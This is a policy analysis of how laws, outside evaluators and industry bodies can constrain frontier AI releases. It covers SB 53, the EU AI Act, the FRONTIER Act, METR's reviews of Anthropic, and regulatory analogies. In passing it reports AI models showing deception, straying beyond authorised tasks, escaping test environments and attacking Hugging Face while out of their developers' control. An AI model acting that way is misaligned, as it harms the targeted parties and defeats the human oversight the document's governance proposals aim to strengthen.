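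Internal rules do sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to the September 2026 Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

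OpenAI ran those tests, set the standard and made the decision, and none of these accounts mentions an outside body ordering it. The company was under unusual pressure at the time. A few days earlier it had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment again, and had paused training for the second time in three months. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have held the model back without that pressure. Still, the company gave up a planned flagship release because of its own test results, so these frameworks can affect what developers release.

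### What the laws require

California and New York punish developers that break transparency rules. The EU can go further and take a model off the market. A bill in Congress would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | None in the statute |
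| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No power to block a model on safety grounds |
| AI Act (EU) | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
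| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Bill in committee | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order | Temporary emergency orders |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report with their assessments of catastrophic risk before or at the launch of a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. They must regularly send that office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

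A developer can comply with all of this and still release a model with terrible test results, if its framework permits the release. It can also change the framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 is mainly meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, says the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets government check their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois.

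The duty to follow one's own framework has already led to a public dispute. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it the company undertook to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers:

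- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tier. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, and these rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But that framework has no assessment for loss of control, and in July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices line up with specific regulations.

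On the facts Forlini gives, the watchdog has the stronger argument, because explaining how practices line up with a law is different from assigning the tiers that the company promised. By early December, no penalty or ruling on the allegation had been publicly reported. A finding against OpenAI might not have affected the models anyway. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, and the company could correct the fault by publishing the missing tiers while still selling all three models. Breaking a promise to withhold a dangerous model would be far more serious, but SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The Attorney General might seek an injunction under California's general law against unlawful business practices, though that approach looks untested for SB 53.

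The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the final version drops the ban and follows California's approach instead. Developers must publish and follow a framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. None of these duties requires a model to pass a safety test.

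The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses such a request can be fined under Article 101, as can one that withholds documents or access.

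A private evaluator appointed by the Commission could therefore do work that leads to a model leaving the European market. But the evaluator would have no power of its own, and the process would usually begin after launch. Another weakness, according to Martino Lena, is that most providers show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, which lets them decide much of what counts as relevant and what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission can reject their reasoning, but it often starts from definitions that the providers wrote.

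### Emergency powers and lawsuits

The American government has broad security powers, but Congress wrote none of them to license AI releases. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad. In January 2025 the department issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers to report their safety-test results, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. During a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A determined administration might stretch one of these laws to delay a release, but the developer would probably go to court.

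In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to its announcement *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued it in mid-November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, and its title page does not cite SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies while testing models it knew to be dangerous.

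Florida's attorney general went further in September, asking a court to stop OpenAI from advancing its frontier models at all (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). There was no public report of a ruling in either state by early December. An injunction could block a release, and a private tester's report could be useful evidence for one. But a prosecutor would have to bring the case and a judge would have to accept a legal theory that is new for AI, which could take longer than the model stays on sale.

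Members of Congress reacted to the same attack. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with bipartisan support, details how such a power could work alongside private testers.

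The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private "independent verification organizations". Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire one. OpenAI supports the bill. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes it as embedding outside evaluators in the labs. The bill would require ongoing assessment and, on request, timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It also contains something like the pass mark missing from Hassabis's proposal. Safeguards would have to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, though two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether they are.

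If the evaluator finds a serious weakness that is not an emergency, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the weakness, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. By day 30 the developer must send the government its own report, including the evaluator's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the assessment. The bill fines a developer that skips these steps, but one that completes them can release the model without a fine, even if the evaluator has judged its plans inadequate. Later regulations might close this gap, since the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing won't change how companies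 behave unless they are required to fix the deficiencies it finds.

If the evaluator decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", however, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and needs a fresh finding to be renewed. The developer can seek an expedited hearing and then go to court. The evaluator cannot impose a pause itself, and the Secretary does not have to act on its referral.

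The bill would also require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, a less noticeable clause that could matter more in ordinary cases. The federal Attorney General, or the attorney general of a participating state, could seek an injunction to enforce that duty. If a framework made certain safeguards a condition of release, a court could hold the company to it. Developers would then have a good reason to leave such conditions out, unless the Under Secretary made them a minimum requirement for frameworks.

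The bill would also override state rules on frontier-model transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. It would leave generally applicable laws in force, so California could probably still pursue the nuisance claim in its lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act is some way from becoming law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor. If the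 bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Ways to avoid an open fight

A developer that expects a bad result can often avoid having to defy it by declining the test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has typically tested frontier models before release, but it depends on developers' cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute would not get access to these models either, according to reports collected by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

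In the second episode, Politico's sources said the White House had asked the companies to withhold the models from the British until American authorities had tested them, so it would be unfair to accuse the companies of evading the tests. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions when the article appeared. Martino Lena allows that good faith, commercial judgement and outside pressure could each explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. The launches still went ahead, and a respected tester could not insist on seeing the models first.

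Choosing another tester is even easier, because under the White House accord each company picks its own auditor. International rules partly prevent this among accredited ISO certifiers, who cannot take over a certificate that another certifier has suspended, so the developer would have to apply from the beginning. Evaluators of frontier models have no equivalent rule, so a developer whose contract keeps the first result confidential can hire a second evaluator and publish only the better report. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by requiring every assessment to be sent to the government as soon as the developer receives it. Elon Musk has suggested that the leading labs test one another's models, and those testers would at least have no wish to please the developer.

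A developer can also release the model only to selected customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations to find and fix security flaws. This can be a sensible response to a dangerous capability, because the developer knows who the users are and can cut them off. It can also let the developer earn money from a model that would fail a public review. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act treat supplying a model to outside customers as deployment, even if there are only a few, but they exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a company could be tempted to call a large commercial trial an evaluation.

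The developer can also use the model only internally, to write code, run experiments and train its successor. These uses may be most of what a frontier developer wants from a new model in the first months. A rule that covers only release would not restrict them, and internal use is not obviously safer than release. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a September briefing that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that they were running models without the usual safeguards when those models broke into other companies' systems.

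The Hugging Face attack is the clearest example. California's complaint describes hundreds of agents, running on unreleased models, attacking the company for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Because the models had not been released, no certifier or pre-release reviewer could have prevented the attack by refusing to approve a launch. SB 53 requires reports on internal risks but gives no power to stop internal use. The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the market, and its preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect other people's rights. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would explicitly cover internal use, which may be their most useful feature.

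### Why downloadable weights cannot come back

Finding a failure after release is still useful when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can switch the model off or add a filter for every user at once, or close individual accounts. If the weights are downloadable, the developer loses that control once other people have copied the files.

If a certifier withdrew the certificate a month after such a release, the developer could take down its download page and stop displaying the mark. But it couldn't remove the copies on users' computers or other websites, and it wouldn't have a full list of who held them. It also couldn't disable those copies remotely, because the model runs without contacting the developer. Users could still retrain the model to remove its refusals and share the altered version under another name.

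Legal tools help only a little once the weights are released. Many developers release weights under licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants copyright permission irrevocably. A stricter licence might let the developer end a user's rights, but the developer would still have to find and sue that user, perhaps in another country. The Commission's power to recall a model under the AI Act has the same practical limit. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would not obviously bind a stranger who had already downloaded the files.

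## Does publishing a bad result change what developers do?

An evaluator that cannot stop a release can still publish what it found, but a bad result hurts the developer only if other people react to it. Customers may buy from a rival, investors may value the company lower, staff may object or resign, journalists may keep asking questions, and officials may open an investigation. The evaluator doesn't control these reactions, so it cannot set the size of the penalty. A trivial finding that attracts press coverage may hurt a developer more than a serious one in a technical appendix.

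So far there is little public evidence that publishing a bad result changes what AI developers do. In the most direct study, researchers found a specific, credited fix for only about one serious finding in seven, although companies may have made other fixes without announcing them.

### Why silence ought to look bad

Economists have a well-known argument that good and mediocre sellers will publish their results voluntarily. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. These sellers can stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers who understand this treat silence as a bad sign, so even mediocre sellers disclose their results to avoid being mistaken for the worst.

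Suppose that equal numbers of AI models are safe, middling and poor, and that a customer would pay $90, $60 and $30 a month for them respectively. If every developer keeps its test results private, the customer cannot tell the models apart and pays the average, $60. A developer with a safe model can get $90 by publishing, so it does. The customer now knows that any silent developer has a middling or poor model, and offers $45. Developers with middling models then publish too, because they can get $60 by doing so. Only developers with poor models stay silent, and the customer pays them $30, the same as if they had published.

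The argument depends on the customer knowing that every developer has a result to publish. Suppose instead that half of the models in each grade have never been tested, and that outsiders cannot tell which. Developers with safe or middling results still publish. But for every silent developer hiding a poor result, three have no result to publish, and their models are worth $60 on average. The customer's best estimate for a silent developer's model is therefore $52.50, and a developer that knows its model is poor gets that instead of $30. Ronald Dye worked out this weakness in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If publishing also costs $10, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets, developers with middling results do better by staying silent too, because they would net $50 by publishing and get $54 by staying silent.

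The AI market looks much more like this second case. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. For 813 releases the researchers found no safety disclosure, though the companies may have run tests privately. When almost no developers publish results, a customer learns almost nothing from one developer's silence. Developers can also decline an outside test, so that there is no result to disclose.

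Customers also need results they can compare. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found no agreed terminology or methods for evaluating foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) still described standards for this work as "emerging". *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 published system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. Some of the outside evaluators took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A customer who reads two system cards may be comparing results from different tests, each chosen by the developer of the model tested.

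Buyers also have to notice when a result is missing, and people are not very good at this. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports laboratory experiments in which players with bad results tended to withhold them, and the other players were not suspicious enough of the silence.

Customers who notice a bad result may still not care about it. Someone buying a coding assistant is not the one harmed when a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack, and a security firm might see a high hacking score as a reason to buy the model. For the worst risks, publishing a result is more likely to work by persuading officials than by persuading customers.

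### The Belfer Center's count

The main evidence on how companies respond is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and indicated what might be a credible hazard according to developers' public safety frameworks. Using the developers' own frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as something it never considered a risk.

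The researchers then checked how the company responded to each finding. They counted a response only if it was a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no such response. The researchers found that governments had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but had taken binding action in only one case.

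Casper and his co-authors limit their conclusion to public evidence, so a developer that fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as having made no response. Companies have ordinary reasons to do either. Their lawyers may dislike anything that reads as an admission, and a detailed account of a repaired safeguard can help the next attacker. The share of findings that companies actually ignored is therefore probably below 86%, but nobody outside the companies can tell how far below.

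The 25 findings that did get a response also don't clearly show that publication prompted it. Evaluators often tell the developer about a problem before telling the public, so the developer may have acted on the private warning. To measure what publicity adds, researchers would need to compare these findings with similar ones that evaluators reported only in private, which are hard to obtain because they aren't public.

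The low count is still a problem for anyone who relies on public reports as a sanction. A customer or regulator can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, so neither can safely decide whether to ease or increase pressure on the company.

### METR and Anthropic's August risk report

METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic in 2026 give a closer view of one evaluator and one developer. They show that METR has some influence over what Anthropic writes about its risks, but much less over what Anthropic does.

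In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one. In May, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but judged the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so that readers could see what the criticism had changed.

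The dispute over the August report concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. The company meets the threshold if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings two years' progress at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher.

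METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to the private version of the report and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since a reader could take "less than two" to mean 1.2.

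Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and described the threshold in successive versions of its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares those versions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR's access to Anthropic's internal data begins; it lasts until 29 October |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report, which puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
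| 26 October | The first prospectus warns that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | An amended prospectus adds that this has already happened once, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report and a wider assessment of Anthropic's acceleration |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives Anthropic's view that this model does not meet the threshold, with some uncertainty |
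| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because the policy also applies when the company only expects the doubling. Anthropic based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The sources do not show that METR's review caused the determination. The two came five days apart, but Anthropic had warned investors that it was close to the threshold, three days before METR published anything about it. The determination was also not an admission that METR had been right about July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

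METR may still have influenced Anthropic before publishing. It had spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its researchers, and Anthropic had reviewed the text for redactions. Securities law is another possible cause. A company can be liable to investors for a misleading prospectus, so a lawyer checking the filing would have had good reason to insist on a careful statement even if METR had never visited.

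It is also unclear what Anthropic will do differently. Under its policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work more closely, do more security research and systematically check its models' alignment. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

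METR's wider assessment did get attention. On the day it was published, AP (2026) reported its main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. A subpoena would be a much more serious consequence than bad press, but only Congress could issue one.

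### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Publication has had a clearer effect in other markets, most famously restaurants. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with an A, B or C after each hygiene inspection. Many cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, starting at different times, and others let owners choose.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie used these differences in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), comparing restaurants' inspection scores and revenue from tax records before and after the cards arrived, and between cities with different rules. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores also improved there, and improved somewhat less where display was voluntary. Jin and Leslie estimated, by comparing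 Los Angeles with the rest of California, that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%.

The hospital result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading had the same drop. This criticism does not apply to the revenue figures, which are still decent evidence that diners paid attention to the cards. The rise in scores is harder to interpret, since inspectors may have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away.

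Los Angeles also met almost every condition of the disclosure argument. County inspectors visited whether or not the owner wanted them and scored every kitchen on the same scale. A diner who saw no grade card could assume the restaurant had been inspected and wonder about the result. The diner also risked getting sick and could eat next door instead. The study is therefore good evidence for compulsory inspection with a simple grade at the door, but weaker evidence for a voluntary test with a long report on the evaluator's website.

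The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the one rough equivalent of the cards in AI. It gives AI companies letter grades from A+ to F, covering areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The grades are easy to compare, unlike most evaluation reports. But they rate companies, so a customer cannot use them to choose between two models from the same developer. Part of the evidence also comes from a survey of the companies themselves.

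### What the developer lets the evaluator publish

An evaluator that needs confidential data usually has to give the developer some control over what it publishes. The terms can vary even between the same two organisations. For an October review of another part of the August risk report, Anthropic had the right to redact any passage or veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about this review, but it can't show how often developers use a veto, because the public would never see a blocked review.

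The terms for the November work were better. Anthropic could redact information that was not already public, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with such a statement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

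McCandlish's reason is serious, because evidence about why research has sped up could help a competitor speed up too. But confidentiality means outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Brinsa reports that the assessment's main benchmark analysis showed scores rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, but that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A sceptic could therefore dismiss the finding based on the public evidence, and can't see the confidential evidence that might change their mind.

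Developers have sometimes accepted less control over publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, and let METR publish the report without their approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes, however, that the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

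*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also considers exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part. But if readers follow Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, they have reason to suspect the worst of a company that has had a review and won't publish the findings. A contract that keeps the whole review secret protects the developer much better. An evaluator that has to accept an exit clause should therefore at least insist on announcing the review before it starts.

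Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, whatever the contract allows. If a model has helped testers through a difficult step in making a pathogen, the transcript would help other people too. The evaluator can still publish the verdict, but readers can't check it without the transcript. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sharing confidential findings in tiers. The developer and a body overseeing the evaluators would receive the full report, a business using the model would receive the findings relevant to its own system, and wider lessons would circulate only as anonymous totals. This protects secrets well, but the totals wouldn't show which developer had failed, so any pressure on that developer would have to come from its customers or from the oversight body, which would need some power of its own.

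Many reports also come too late to affect a release. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it covered. In that time, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A late report can still affect the next model or a developer's reputation, but customers cannot use it to decide whether to adopt a model at launch.

### A duty to answer

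Miranda Bogen wants developers to be required to fix the problems that outside tests find. She also told Rubio-Licht that testing needs measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the relevant outside parties, and a clear division of responsibilities. She warned that without these, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". The Belfer Center's researchers reached a similar conclusion after comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

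*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes how the repair stage could work. The developer would document how it had responded to a finding and why, and send this to the evaluator and the oversight body. The evaluator would then test the model again to confirm that the fix worked in real use and had not broken something else. This retest is the most useful part of the proposal because, without it, a developer could close a finding by describing a fix that doesn't work.

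A membership rule might be enough to make developers explain how they responded to a fault, though making them repair it would take a law or an enforceable contract. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could require each member to reply publicly to every serious finding within 30 days, stating what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. A member could still refuse to fix the fault, but researchers repeating the Belfer count could then distinguish a refusal from an unannounced repair.

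## How have private bodies in other industries gained power over their members?

Whether members follow a rule, including one that requires them to answer serious findings, depends on what they lose by ignoring it. Private bodies in other industries have disciplined their members effectively when someone controlled something the members needed, such as permission to trade, insurance, shelf space in shops or access to the card networks. That control usually came from outside the body, and sometimes only years after the body was founded.

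Private bodies vary in how much power they have over their members, as five cases show. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American brokers, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear power stations. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) gives video games their age ratings. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets out how shops and payment processors must protect card data. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, had almost no power over its members in its first decade.

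| Body | Founded | When real leverage arrived | What a member can lose | Who takes it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | 1939, under another name | Partly in 1939, fully in 1983 | The right to deal in securities with the public | FINRA, under federal law and subject to government review |
| INPO | 1979 | 1988 | Insurance, senior managers' jobs, permission to run the plant | The industry's insurer, company boards, the federal regulator |
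| ESRB | 1994 | Mid-1990s | Shelf space and access to consoles | Retailers and console makers |
| PCI DSS | 2004 | 2006–2007 | Money, and in the end the ability to take cards | Card companies, through banks |
| Responsible Care | 1989 in the US | No clear moment; outside certification came in the 2000s | Membership of a trade association | The association, which had expelled nobody by 2000 |

### FINRA and the right to trade

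FINRA's power rests on a law that makes membership compulsory. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their own members, and the National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939. Membership was voluntary at first, but the association could forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so non-members paid the same prices as the public. From the mid-1960s, the SEC directly supervised brokers that stayed outside the association. Congress ended this option in 1983, and since then brokers that deal with the public have generally had to belong to a registered association. In 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

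Expulsion therefore ends a firm's brokerage business, and the threat of it gives FINRA's milder sanctions some of their force. An investigation usually begins with a demand for documents or testimony. FINRA has no subpoena power, but it can suspend or expel a member for refusing to comply. Most cases end in a settlement. If a case does not settle, FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint, and a panel hears it. The panel is usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, and it can order a censure, a fine, a suspension or expulsion. The loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty, and after that to a federal appeals court. An appeal to the SEC normally puts a fine on hold, but FINRA's rules let an expulsion take effect at once.

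Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, went to court over whether FINRA could expel it before the SEC reviewed the decision. In 2022, a FINRA panel had ordered Alpine's expulsion for misusing customers' money and told the firm to stop the conduct while it appealed. In 2023, FINRA accused Alpine of breaching the order to stop thousands of times and began an expedited case, which could have put the firm out of business before any SEC review.

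In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not give effect to any expulsion of Alpine until the SEC had reviewed it, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress may hand government power to private parties. The ruling was narrow, because the court was deciding only on a preliminary injunction and let FINRA's hearing go ahead. Alpine then asked the Supreme Court to consider broader arguments, several of which the appeals court had not reached or had found forfeited, according to FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025). The Supreme Court declined the case in June 2025.

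A private AI body with no statute behind it could expel a developer immediately, because the limit in *Alpine* applies to power that comes from the government. The developer would lose its seat at meetings but keep selling its models. The body would also struggle to get evidence, since a developer that ignored a request for test logs would risk only expulsion. And it would lack the protection that courts have given FINRA against damages claims over its disciplinary decisions, which matters when a developer can afford expensive lawyers.

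If Congress gave an AI body FINRA's powers, *Alpine* suggests that a government agency would have to be able to review a ban before it took effect. SEC reviews can take more than a year, so an AI statute would need to provide for a much quicker review or explicitly let the agency hold a model's release while it decides.

### INPO, its insurer and Peach Bottom

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when another meltdown at any plant could have ended nuclear power for all of them.

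Around 2010, 26 utilities ran 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. The team spent two weeks reviewing the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing the report. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

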